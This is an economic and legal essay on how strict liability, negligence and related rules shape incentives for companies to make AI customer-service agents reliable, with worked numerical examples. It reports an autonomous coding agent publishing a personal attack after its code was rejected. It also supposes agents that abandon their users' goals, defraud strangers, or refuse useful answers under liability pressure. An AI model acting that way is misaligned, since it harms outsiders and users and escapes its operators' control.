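# Which liability rules give companies that deploy AI agents the strongest incentive to make them reliable

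## Agents, errors and the economics of preventing them

An AI agent is an AI system that answers questions or takes actions on someone's behalf with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to reply to customers, issue refunds, change bookings and run back-office work. When an agent gives a wrong answer or takes an action that does damage, legal rules called liability rules determine who bears the loss. These rules mostly attract attention after something has gone wrong, but economists have taken more interest in how they affect companies' decisions beforehand. A company has more reason to spend money on preventing its agent's errors if it expects to pay for them than if it expects someone else to.

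That effect raises two questions that are easy to confuse: which rule gives companies the strongest incentive to make their agents reliable, and which gives them an incentive roughly as strong as the harm warrants. The strongest incentive can be greater than the harm warrants.

Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), an economic analysis of the law of civil wrongs, distinguishes three actors. The deployer uses an agent in its own business, the developer builds the model or the agent, and the potential victim is usually a customer. If an online shop runs its support chat on a model rented from an AI company, the shop is the deployer, the AI company is the developer, and a shopper who gets a wrong answer about the returns policy is the potential victim. A company that builds its own agent for its business is both developer and deployer. Herbosch also counts systems with some human supervision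 as agents, which is sensible here because staff look over part of the work of many customer-service chatbots.

### What reliability means

Reliability is how consistently an agent gives correct answers and takes permitted actions across repeated and varied cases, so a high score on a single try does not establish it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models repeatedly on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants, they averaged 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Given several attempts, the same five models could solve every family, so their failures came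 mostly from inconsistency rather than inability.

The 86% figure is not a reliable guide to performance on a support desk. Kelly and colleagues built the tasks from seed questions that at least one model in a trial panel had already got wrong. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and every task was a single exchange with no tools or databases. A text chatbot answering routine questions may do better, while an agent handling a long booking change may do worse.

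The gap matters to a deployer because an inconsistent agent is harder to test. An answer that was right in the trial may be wrong a week later, or when a customer words the question differently. Inconsistency does not change the expected number of errors over a million conversations, which depends only on the average error rate.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four parts: consistency (the same result on repeated runs), robustness (the same result when the wording or surrounding software changes), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail) and safety (how often it breaks its rules, and how badly). The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a general assistant benchmark and a simulated airline service desk where agents issue refunds, change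 bookings and process cancellations. Accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only a little, with larger gains on the service desk than on the more open-ended tasks. The newest models broke the rules much less often than the older ones. The most common remaining violations were wrong charges and wrong refunds, which cost customers money.

Rabanser and colleagues also explain why customer service is a hard case. A programmer who uses a coding assistant reads each suggestion before accepting it and can catch an error before it does harm, but a support chatbot's output is the final action. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten may be a decent assistant but still be unfit to work alone.

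### Three kinds of care and what they cost

Economists use "care" to mean anything a party does, at a cost, to reduce the chance or size of harm. For a deployer, care consists mainly of testing, monitoring and human oversight.

Testing means checking the agent before release and again after each change to the model, the instructions or the connected databases. Its cost barely depends on how many customers later use the agent, but it rises if the agent is inconsistent, because a single run doesn't show how the agent generally behaves. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and wrote five rewordings of each instruction, and a deployer that wants to know how its agent behaves has to do something similar.

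Monitoring means watching the agent in use and correcting the errors found. It catches errors on questions that no tester thought of, but usually only after at least one customer has received a wrong answer. The cost of logging and sampling conversations also grows with traffic.

Human oversight means that a person reviews or approves an output before it takes effect. It is the only one of the three that can stop an individual error before it reaches the customer, but it is also the most expensive, because the cost recurs with every answer reviewed. Herbosch points out that checking every output by hand could in theory avoid the damage but would remove much of the point of having an agent. Where nobody can follow how the agent reached an answer, the reviewer can only check the answer against an independent source, if one exists.

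Predictability directly affects this cost. If an agent's confidence separates good answers from bad ones, staff can review only the answers with low confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had generally become better at making this distinction on the service-desk tasks but not noticeably better on the general ones, so selective review looks more promising for a narrow support agent than for a broad assistant.

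Herbosch notes that errors are unavoidable in any system that runs often enough. Each further gain in accuracy takes much more data and time than the last, until the next preventive measure costs more than the harm it prevents.

### What accident law is for, in the economist's view

That point is where the economic theory of accident law would have a deployer stop. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, takes the social goal to be the lowest possible sum of two things, the cost of care and the expected losses from accidents. If x is spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending and h the harm an accident does, the goal is to minimise

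x + p(x)h.

More care is worthwhile as long as the next dollar spent on it reduces expected harm by more than a dollar. In Shavell's example, moderate care costs 3 and cuts expected losses from 15 to 10, while high care costs 6 and cuts them to 8. The total cost is 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so moderate care is best, even though high care would mean fewer accidents.

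The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a fuller version of this goal in 1970, as summarised by Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998). He held that, apart from serving justice, accident law should minimise accident losses, prevention costs on both sides, the cost of spreading losses through insurance and the cost of running the legal system. The simpler two-part sum leaves out the last two costs.

A rule of no liability, the default when no other rule applies, leaves the loss with the person who suffers it. The deployer then gains nothing from taking care except the benefit to its reputation or conscience.

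Under strict liability, the deployer pays for the harm its agent causes, however careful it was.

Under negligence, the deployer pays only if it took less than the level of care the law requires, known as due care.

The cheapest cost avoider is the party who can reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention at the lowest expense. A liability rule based on this idea makes that party bear the loss, and it might be the deployer, the developer or even the customer. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, generally assigns the role to the developer, who controls the training data, design and safeguards, but makes an exception where a user understands an agent's limits and relies on it anyway. A company that uses an agent to serve its own customers, knowing roughly how often it errs, could well fall under that exception.

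### The support-agent example

A numerical case makes the rules easier to compare. Its figures are invented, and they describe no actual company.

A deployer runs a support agent that handles 1,000,000 questions a year. Without any care, 1% of the answers are wrong in a way that costs a customer $200. That makes 10,000 harmful errors and a yearly loss of $2.0 million. The deployer can add three measures, in a fixed order:

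- testing, for $300,000 a year, which cuts the loss to $1.0 million
- monitoring, for a further $250,000, which cuts it to $0.6 million
- human review, for a further $500,000, which cuts it to $0.3 million

In the example, $500,000 for human review of a million questions comes to 50 cents per question, or about a minute of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour. Staff would have to limit their review to the answers most likely to go wrong.

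The total cost is $2.0 million with no care, $1.3 million with testing, $1.15 million with testing and monitoring, and $1.35 million with human review added, so testing plus monitoring is best. Comparing the cost of preventing each error gives the same answer. If every harmful error still costs $200, testing prevents 5,000 of them at $60 each and monitoring prevents another 2,000 at $125 each. Human review prevents 1,500 more, but at $333 each, which is more than the $200 it saves a customer. Testing and monitoring leave 3,000 errors a year, which cause $0.6 million in harm. This is the residual loss, the harm that remains after the deployer has taken all the care worth taking.

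### Why strict liability and negligence lead to the same choice

The deployer minimises its own costs rather than the total, and its costs depend on the liability rule. The table gives these costs in millions of dollars a year, assuming that every customer who loses money claims it and that courts make no mistakes. Under negligence, the court has set due care at testing plus monitoring.

| Care in place | Cost of care | Remaining loss | Total cost | Deployer's cost, no liability | Deployer's cost, strict liability | Deployer's cost, negligence |
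|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Testing | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Testing and monitoring | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Testing, monitoring and human review | 1.05 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.05 |

With no liability, preventive measures only cost the deployer money, so it takes none. Customers lose $2.0 million a year, most of which the deployer could have prevented cheaply.

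Under strict liability, the deployer's cost equals the total cost in every row. The deployer therefore minimises both by testing and monitoring, and pays $0.6 million in damages rather than take further precautions.

Negligence also leads the deployer to choose testing and monitoring, but for a different reason. Those two measures meet the standard of due care and free the deployer from liability, so adding human review would only raise its costs by $500,000. Doing less would also cost more. A deployer that only tests pays $1.3 million for the testing and the whole remaining loss, compared with $0.55 million for meeting the standard. The reasoning does not depend on these figures. A deployer that takes less than due care bears the total cost of care and losses, which is never lower than the total at the best level of care, and at that level the deployer does not pay damages. Shavell (2008),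 in *Liability for Accidents*, credits the first proof to a 1973 article by J. P. Brown.

The two rules do differ in who bears the residual loss. Under strict liability the deployer pays the $0.6 million, while under negligence 3,000 customers lose $200 each and have no claim against anyone. In this sort of economic analysis, those outcomes are equally good. Shavell concedes that ideas of fairness, such as the principle that a wrongdoer should compensate the victim, matter a great deal to people, but he leaves them out of the model for convenience. He would leave the distribution of money between companies and customers to taxes and transfers. Someone who thinks a company should pay for any harm its agent causes has a reason to prefer strict liability that is not reflected in the table.

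A deployer that drops monitoring is $150,000 a year worse off under strict liability. Under negligence it is $750,000 worse off, because it becomes liable for the whole remaining loss. Negligence therefore gives the stronger incentive to keep monitoring, but no incentive to take precautions beyond that. The penalty under negligence would be smaller in legal systems where a careless party pays only for the extra harm its carelessness caused. Schäfer and Schönenberger give German law as an example. Here that extra harm is $0.4 million, and dropping monitoring would leave the deployer $150,000 worse off, the same as under strict liability.

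### The strongest incentive and the best one

Neither rule, as described, gives the strongest incentive available. If courts made the deployer pay double damages for every harmful error, testing and monitoring would cost it $1.75 million ($0.55 million in care and $1.2 million in damages), and adding human review would lower the total to $1.65 million. The deployer would therefore add human review, and harmful errors would fall from 3,000 to 1,500. The agent would be more reliable, but the deployer would have spent an extra $500,000 on care to prevent $300,000 in harm. Shavell makes the same point about driving. Punishing drivers severely for causing accidents might well be the best rule if the only goal were to have as few accidents as possible, but it no longer looks best once the benefits of driving are counted.

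The $200 figure may be too low, since a wrong answer can also take up a customer's afternoon on the phone and reduce their trust in the company. If the true loss is more than about $333 per error, human review costs less than the losses it prevents and belongs in the best package. That is a reason to measure the harm properly. If damages equal the true loss, plain strict liability would lead the deployer to hire the reviewers without doubling damages.

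### The conditions behind the result

The two rules are equivalent only under certain assumptions, most of them generous. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run and that the parties are risk neutral, so that a 10% chance of paying $100,000 is as bad as a certain loss of $10,000. Damages must also equal the harm, the deployer must have the money to pay them, and customers must claim every loss. The deployer chooses how carefully to run the agent, but not how much to use it or for which tasks. The customer cannot reduce the risk by double-checking an answer, and the developer cannot reduce it by improving the model. The deployer is the cheapest cost avoider in the example because no other party can reduce the risk.

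Courts need far more information under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a court has to establish that the agent caused the loss and how large the loss was. Under negligence, it must also determine what care the deployer took and what care would have been best, which requires knowing what each measure costs and how well it works. In the example, the first four columns of the table give this information, but a real court would have to reconstruct it from the conflicting evidence of the two parties.

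Because the victims are the deployer's own customers, market pressure could make liability matter less here than the model implies, but that pressure seems weak for support agents. Shavell observes that customers who know a product's risks perfectly will pay less for a riskier one, which gives the seller the right incentive without any liability. But shoppers do not see a chatbot's error rate before they buy, and most of them use the chatbot only afterwards, when they have a problem and the company already has their money. Reputation presumably gives companies some incentive to prevent errors, especially those that customers notice. A customer who is wrongly told that no refund is due may never learn that the answer was a mistake, and one who does find out still has to decide whether $200 is worth a claim.

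## The case for making the deployer pay for every harmful error

In the support-agent example, strict liability and negligence led the deployer to the same level of care, so the case for strict liability depends on choices that the example left out. A real deployer also decides whether to take precautions that no court will ever hear about, how much to use the agent, and which tasks to give it.

### Precautions that no court would ask about

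A customer who wants to prove that a deployer was careless has to name something the deployer should have done. The customer can easily point to missing test records, but will find it much harder to show that the deployer should have rewritten a confusing returns page or put a more experienced employee in charge of the agent's instructions.

Suppose keeping the returns page clear costs $40,000 a year in staff time and prevents 500 of the 3,000 remaining errors, which saves customers $100,000. Under strict liability, the deployer would have to pay for those errors, so it does the work and saves a net $60,000. Under negligence, a deployer that already tests and monitors owes nothing for those errors, so the work would cost it $40,000 and save it nothing. Shavell made the general point in 1980 that, under negligence, companies will often choose the wrong level of anything courts leave out of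 the standard of due care.

Safety research was one of Shavell's examples. Suppose the deployer could spend $200,000 developing software that checks each promised refund against the order database before the customer sees the answer, and that this would cut the remaining loss by $300,000 a year. Under strict liability, the investment would pay for itself in eight months. Under negligence, it would save the deployer nothing, and once the software exists, a court may start to treat it as part of due care, which would raise the standard the deployer has to meet.

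Even when courts know about a precaution, customers may struggle to prove that the company failed to take it. Geistfeld (2026) writes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many legal scholars expect the opacity of AI decisions to make negligence infeasible to prove in ordinary cases, and that this is a reason for strict liability in mainstream theory. Geistfeld thinks the mainstream view neglects insurance. He argues that strict liability makes customers pay for insurance through the price, even if they are already insured against the same injury, and that this duplicated cost could exceed the gain in safety. The objection has some force for bodily injury. But hardly anyone insures against a wrong answer about a $200 refund, so customers who use a support agent have little insurance to duplicate.

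### Whether to use the agent at all

Shavell's main argument in 1980 was about the activity level, meaning how much someone does a risky thing, as distinct from how carefully. Under negligence, drivers who take due care pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they consider only their own benefit when deciding how far to drive, even though each extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability they expect to pay for that risk and drive only when the trip is worth it. Similarly, if careful taxi firms do not pay for pedestrians' injuries, fares are too low and people take too many rides.

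The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to replace its support staff with an AI agent. Suppose the agent would save $900,000 a year before any spending on care or damages.

| Dollars a year | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on staff | +900,000 | +900,000 |
| Testing and monitoring | −550,000 | −550,000 |
| Damages paid to customers | −600,000 | 0 |
| **Deployer's gain or loss** | **−250,000** | **+350,000** |
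| Customers' uncompensated loss | 0 | −600,000 |
| **Deployer and customers together** | **−250,000** | **−250,000** |

The agent costs $250,000 a year more than it saves under either rule. Under strict liability the deployer bears that loss, so it keeps its staff instead of using the agent. Under negligence the deployer is $350,000 better off with the agent, so it uses it at its customers' expense.

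A deployer can also use the agent for only some tasks. Order-tracking questions might account for half of the staff savings and half of the cost of care, but only $100,000 of the remaining loss, with refund questions accounting for the other $500,000. A strictly liable deployer would then gain $75,000 by using the agent for order tracking and lose $325,000 by using it for refunds, so it would leave refunds to its staff. Under negligence, it would gain $175,000 from each type of question, so it would use the agent for both.

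These figures leave out the mistakes human staff make. If staff errors cost customers $400,000 a year, the agent would add only $200,000 of harm, and replacing the staff would bring an overall gain of $150,000. A company that paid for all of its agent's errors but for none of its employees' errors would still refuse to switch. Strict liability leads to the right choice here only if the company pays for human errors on the same terms.

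Courts could in principle make the activity level part of due care, but Shavell doubts they are equipped to do so. They would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce. In the support-agent case, a judge would have to decide whether the company should have kept its call centre.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) replies to Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI. He argues that negligence is more flexible than this because a court can treat the decision to release a risky model as careless in itself. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. But he accepts that courts reject such claims when social norms permit the risk, as when a truck driver takes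 a longer route to the grocery store for the scenery. A support agent that gets three answers in a thousand wrong seems more like the driver's detour than the harmful drug, so Shavell's argument probably holds for most customer-service agents.

### When customers can foresee the loss

Shavell adds, however, that negligence also produces the right amount of activity if the people at risk are the company's own customers and they judge the risk correctly. In his example, a restaurant that meets the hygiene standard does not pay for the few cases of food poisoning that still occur, but diners who know the risk eat out less often because of it.

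In the support-agent example, the remaining loss averages 60 cents per question. If customers foresaw all of it and paid that much less for the shop's goods, the deployer's revenue would fall by $600,000, turning its $350,000 gain under negligence into a $250,000 loss, the same as under strict liability. If they foresaw only half, revenue would fall by $300,000 and the deployer would still gain $50,000. Under negligence, the deployer would stop using the agent only if customers foresaw more than about 58% of the loss.

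Under negligence, customers would not need to know a particular shop's error rate. The average remaining risk would be enough, because negligence already gives every shop a reason to take due care. Most shoppers probably do not know even that about chatbots. Some may also overestimate the risk and avoid a shop whose agent is worth using. Under strict liability, misjudging the risk does not matter, at least for losses that money can make good, because customers expect to be compensated.

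People who buy nothing from the deployer have no price to negotiate. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a software maintainer's February 2026 report that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after its code was rejected. The agent's operator reportedly had not reviewed the post. The qualification about customers does not cover victims like this, so the activity-level argument applies in full.

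### Treating the agent like an employee

Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, rejects the requirement that the activity be uncommon, but a refund chatbot would probably still not be dangerous enough to qualify. Supporters of strict liability for AI agents have therefore looked to vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

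Lior (2020) argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* that this doctrine should extend to AI, mostly for economic reasons. The company behind an agent is well placed to select, train and monitor it, and the agent has no money to compensate a victim. Lior also relies on Shavell's point that a company that pays for harm regardless of fault has a reason to limit how much it uses the agent.

Lior would treat whoever is best able to monitor and guide the agent as its employer, and would hold several parties jointly liable if more than one fits. If a shopping mall's guard robot runs over an infant, the likely employer is the mall, which chose the patrol route and could watch the robot remotely. The designer shares liability if it knew about the malfunction and did not update the software. A shop that writes its support agent's instructions and can read the conversation logs is in much the same position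 as the mall.

A test based on control could backfire, though, because deployers might escape liability by supervising their agents less, as Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents*. Kolt would instead consider each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. That seems better for reliability, since a deployer wouldn't lose its ability to prevent harm by choosing not to read its agents' logs.

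*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) supports the employee comparison for a different reason. A company that hires human writers is liable for their inaccuracies. If it could avoid that liability by using AI, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot, it would have a reason to replace the writers even if the AI did worse work. Schneier accepts that liability might make many current uses of agents commercially unattractive. By Shavell's reasoning, this counts in favour of liability, provided the uses that disappear are those whose harms and expenses outweigh their benefits.

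An employer is usually not liable when an employee abandons the job to pursue some private purpose, which lawyers call a frolic. Lior argues that this limit does not apply to AI agents because they have no private purposes. Yao disagrees, and compares an agent that changes its own goals without checking with the user to an employee on a frolic. Ramakrishnan imagines a user sending an agent to buy party supplies, and the agent defrauding a stranger in an unrelated exchange along the way. In his view, making the user pay would stretch employer liability a long way. If courts applied the frolic limit to AI agents, deployers would escape liability for some of their agents' strangest failures and would have less reason to test for them.

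### Can an agent be negligent?

Even without that exception, vicarious liability would not make the deployer pay for every harmful error. An employer pays only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, which in most accident cases means carelessness. A shop assistant who carefully checks the returns policy and still gives a wrong answer may have committed no legal wrong. To apply the doctrine to an AI agent, a court needs a standard for the agent's own "negligence", and Ramakrishnan argues that there is often no sensible one.

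One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a model that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If the model made the answer up, it resembles a professional who invents facts for a client. But if it took the answer from a faulty database supplied by its developer, the court would have to ask whether the model should have distrusted the database. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd for the developer's liability to depend on that, when the real issue is whether the developer was careless in supplying the information. An AI support agent that repeats an outdated returns page would raise the same problem for a deployer.

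Some scholars would instead compare the agent's error rate with a benchmark, such as the error rate of competent human staff. This suits support desks better than most settings, because people have long done the same job. But if staff give harmful wrong answers to 0.4% of questions, the agent in the example, which errs on 0.3% with testing and monitoring, would meet the standard, and the deployer would pay for none of its 3,000 errors. The rule would then work much like negligence, except that the standard would apply to results instead of precautions.

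The benchmark would also become less useful as agents spread. Ramakrishnan points out that if nearly all competent doctors use the same diagnostic model, comparing the model with the profession amounts to comparing it with itself. He sees no natural comparison group for general-purpose agents. If a home assistant malfunctions and the house burns down, it is unclear which people or other agents a court should compare it with.

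Lior replies that nobody has to find the agent liable, because an AI system cannot be liable and the company behind it is liable in its own right. This avoids the problem but gives up much of the employee analogy. One of the rulings Lior quotes, from the District of Columbia, limits the employer's liability to that of the employee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* instead lists a firmer basis for vicarious liability among the reasons to place legal duties on agents themselves. Lawmakers would still have to decide what those duties require of a support agent.

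Ramakrishnan prefers negligence overall but sees one advantage in vicarious liability. Negligence law generally gives people no claim for purely financial loss unless they have a contract or some other special relationship with the defendant. If an agent defrauds an outsider to keep its user's business profitable, the outsider may have no negligence claim against a careless developer. Vicarious liability for the agent's fraud could fill that gap, although fraud normally requires intent. Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do, but Ramakrishnan thinks it is enough that an agent pursues ends in service of its goals. For support agents, the gap matters mostly to outsiders, since customers usually have a contract with the deployer.

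### Enterprise liability and its limits

A rule that ignores fault would avoid the question of whether an agent was negligent. In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) made an early case for strict liability for AI. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) proposes a broad version in which manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical harm arising from the use of their AI systems, even if no one was careless.

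Logue sets three conditions for such a rule:

- The company is the cheapest cost avoider among the parties whose behaviour liability can change.
- Consumers do not respond to the risk. They misjudge it, and their health and disability insurers do not charge them more for using risky AI products, so they have no financial reason to choose safer ones.
- The risk that remains is idiosyncratic, meaning that it strikes people separately rather than all at once, and it is insurable. The company can then reasonably include the cost of cover in its price.

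Logue thinks physical injuries from systems such as self-driving cars and medical AI meet all three. If injuries happen one at a time and for unrelated reasons, a company with many customers can roughly predict how many will occur each year and spread the cost. He would replace state lawsuits with a federal compensation scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with set benefits and administrative decisions.

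Financial advice fails the third condition. Even if an AI adviser gives sound advice and carries it out correctly, the market may fall and many clients lose money together. The adviser cannot prevent the fall, and an insurer cannot offset one client's loss against another's good luck. Enterprise liability would in effect make the adviser guarantee its clients' investments. For financial and legal AI, Logue would rely on a heightened duty of care and a duty of loyalty to the client, with strict liability only for failures of execution, such as selling shares when the client said to buy. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, likewise argue that different uses of AI and different kinds of harm call for different rules.

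A support agent falls between these cases. Its errors cost customers money, so Logue's scheme for physical injury would not cover them. But the remaining loss in the example is mostly idiosyncratic, because customers usually lose money for reasons unrelated to one another, and the deployer can recover the cost by raising its prices slightly.

Some errors will affect many customers at once. A faulty update might give everyone who asks the same wrong refund deadline, and if 5,000 customers relied on it, the deployer would owe $1 million, more than its usual loss for a year. The deployer can prevent such errors by testing the agent after each update, and the risk of a large bill gives it a good reason to do so.

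### What counts as an error?

Even under strict liability, the court has to decide whether the agent made an error. This is easiest when the deployer has the right answer. If the agent tells a customer that the refund deadline is 90 days and the company's policy gives 30, the chat record and the policy are enough to show the error. Many actions are also easy to judge. An agent that cancels the wrong booking has made an error, however thoroughly the deployer tested it.

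Advice is a harder case, because reasonable advice can turn out badly. Suppose an airline's agent suggests waiting a week to book because fares on that route usually fall. The customer saves $100 seven times in ten and pays $100 more the other three, so following the advice saves $40 on average. If the airline had to compensate every customer who lost money, each suggestion would cost it $30 on average, while customers kept all the savings. The airline would probably stop giving the advice, even though it makes customers better off on average. This is one example of a wider argument for negligence, which is that deployers can't capture all the benefits their agents provide.

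The obvious solution is to count advice as an error only if it was unreasonable given the information available to the agent at the time. That brings back a question of reasonableness, which strict liability was supposed to avoid, but the question is narrower than in a negligence case. The court has to judge only the advice, perhaps by asking whether a competent travel agent could have given it, and can ignore how the deployer tested and monitored the system. Even a careful deployer has to pay for unreasonable advice, so it still has a reason to take precautions that no court would think of.

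Deployers could also avoid errors by having their agents answer fewer questions. An agent that refers every difficult question to staff will rarely be wrong. This may be an improvement if well-informed employees are available to handle the riskiest questions. But if customers wait an hour on the phone or give up, the deployer has reduced its liability by making the service worse. It would not be liable for that under a rule that covers only wrong answers and wrong actions.

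## The case for making the deployer pay only when it was careless

Strict liability makes a deployer pay even for errors that no worthwhile precaution would have prevented. Under negligence, customers bear those losses, and the deployer pays only if it skipped a precaution that a court thinks it should have taken. How well negligence works depends on how courts decide which precautions a deployer should have taken, and on how much the deployer pays for skipping one.

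### The Hand formula, one measure at a time

The best-known test of due care comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden B of a precaution (here, keeping someone on board) with the probability P of an accident multiplied by the loss L it would cause. An owner who leaves out a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L.

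Herbosch applies the test to companies that rely on AI agents. A company may rely on an agent without further oversight if that oversight would cost far more than it is worth, but it is careless if it fails to take precautions that are not unduly burdensome.

In the support-agent example, a court would take the three measures in order and compare the cost of each with the expected loss it prevents.

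| Measure | Cost per year | Expected loss prevented | Part of due care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| Monitoring | $250,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| Human review | $500,000 | $300,000 | No |

Under a negligence rule, a deployer that tests and monitors its agent has met the standard of care, so a customer cannot win by pointing out that nobody reviewed the agent's answers.

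The court has to assess each measure separately. Human review costs $500,000 but would prevent only $300,000 of the remaining $600,000 loss. If the court compared the cost of review with the whole remaining loss, it would wrongly conclude that review was worthwhile. It could make the same mistake by judging all three measures as a package, which costs $1.05 million and prevents $1.7 million of harm, because the large return on testing makes up for the poor return on review.

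Due care also rises with the harm each error causes. Human review pays for itself once an error costs a customer more than about $333, so above that point a deployer without reviewers would be careless.

### The jump in liability

Suppose the deployer cuts its monitoring budget by a tenth. It saves $25,000, but the weaker monitoring lets through another $30,000 of customer losses. Under strict liability, the deployer pays $30,000 more in damages and ends up $5,000 worse off. Under negligence, it paid no damages before the cut, but the cut puts it below the standard of care. It then owes the entire remaining loss of $630,000 and ends up $605,000 worse off.

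This jump is the main reason to think negligence might give the stronger incentive. A small lapse that takes a deployer just below the standard of care adds little to what it can expect to pay under strict liability, but a great deal under negligence. That penalty is so much larger than what the deployer saves by the lapse that the incentive could survive even if many customers never made a claim.

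Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that following good practice on testing and safeguards will give some protection in court. He expects lawyers and compliance staff to have less influence under strict liability, which would leave more decisions to businesspeople and programmers who may be less sensitive to risk. This seems plausible for rare disasters but less convincing for a support desk, where a strictly liable company would see the cost of its agent's errors in its accounts every month.

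### When carelessness did not cause the error

Mark Grady, in *A New Positive Economic Theory of Negligence* (1983), and Marcel Kahan, in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (1989), objected that this jump comes from ignoring the rule that a careless defendant normally pays only for harm its carelessness caused. Suppose the owner of a cricket ground should have built a ten-foot fence but built a nine-foot one. The owner pays for windows broken by balls that cross between nine and ten feet, but not for those broken by higher balls, which a ten-foot fence would not have stopped either.

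On this view, the deployer that trimmed its monitoring owes $30,000, not $630,000. It ends up $5,000 worse off, exactly as under strict liability, and the jump disappears. Negligence still gives the deployer a reason to take due care, so the objection shows only that this reason may be no stronger than under strict liability.

The causation requirement is hard to apply to an AI agent. If the deployer drops monitoring altogether, harmful errors rise from 3,000 to 5,000 a year, but a customer may not be able to show that monitoring would have prevented the error that harmed them. According to Herbosch, a claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not. If customers have only the overall figures, the probability that monitoring would have prevented any given error is 40% (2,000 out of 5,000), so all 5,000 claims could fail.

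| What the court makes a careless deployer pay for | Damages after dropping monitoring | Effect on the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Every error | $1,000,000 | $750,000 worse off |
| Only the errors monitoring would have prevented | $400,000 | $150,000 worse off |
| Only errors that a customer can show monitoring would probably have prevented, using overall figures | $0 | $250,000 better off |

In the last row, the deployer saves the whole cost of monitoring and pays nothing, so negligence gives it no reason to monitor.

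Conversation logs would often help establish whether the deployer was careless. If the agent had been giving the same wrong refund deadline for six weeks, a customer who received it in the sixth week could plausibly argue that monitoring would have caught it by then, though the first customer to receive it probably could not.

Courts can also relax the requirement. When a company fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning, because this is hard to prove. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be similarly flexible where the ordinary rules would shut out a whole category of people with plausible claims. If a court presumed that monitoring would have caught the error, the full jump would return. Herbosch suggests wider use of probabilistic causation, which courts now apply mostly in medical cases. Under that approach, each of the 5,000 customers would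 receive 40% of their loss, or $80, for a total of $400,000, the amount Grady and Kahan's argument implies.

### Benefits the company cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence mainly because strict liability may lead a company to abandon activities whose total benefits exceed their total costs. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm it causes, but it rarely receives the full value of the benefits it creates.

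Ramakrishnan considers a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask will benefit, but a few may use the answer to harm themselves. If the developer must pay whenever that happens, it may make the model refuse far more often than is desirable. Under negligence, the developer pays only if answering was unjustified. A court can count the loss of useful answers from a stricter model as part of the burden of the precaution.

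One reply to this argument comes from an 1880 English case about a traction engine that set fire to a haystack. The court said that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. Ramakrishnan answers that markets do not work so neatly, and suggests that liability has probably driven some highly beneficial vaccines off the market. Besides affecting whether a company releases a product, the choice of rule can influence which markets the company enters and which questions its model will answer.

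Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would solve the problem, because even a generously subsidised developer would save money by suppressing any kind of answer that might lead to a claim. To prevent this, a subsidy would have to reward specific answers in specific circumstances, and he thinks no legislature is likely to design one that does.

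Most of this argument concerns developers, and it is weaker for deployers. A developer releases a general-purpose model that strangers can put to thousands of uses, many of which the developer cannot foresee or easily insure against. A shop that deploys an agent gives it one job, which mainly benefits the shop's own customers, so the shop can recover some of the value of good service through its prices and repeat business.

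However, the shop cannot charge for all of the benefit its agent brings to customers. Shoppers do not see how helpful a chatbot is before they buy, so a shop with an excellent agent may not be able to charge more. They do not see its error rate either, which is partly why strict liability looked better earlier. Suppose the agent that costs $250,000 a year more than it saves, counting customer losses, also spares customers waiting time worth $400,000. Using it would bring an overall gain of $150,000, so the right choice would be to adopt it. If the shop could not charge for any of the time saved, it would adopt the agent under negligence but reject it under strict liability.

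The argument therefore depends on how much of the benefit the deployer captures. It has some force for a hospital whose agent helps patients find care, and for public services that charge nothing. For an ordinary retailer, the benefits that go to others may be small, and a negligence rule would then excuse a careful company from paying for harm with little outside benefit to justify it. Herbosch makes a similar criticism of current law on developers, which spares them some liability whether or not their products benefit anyone else.

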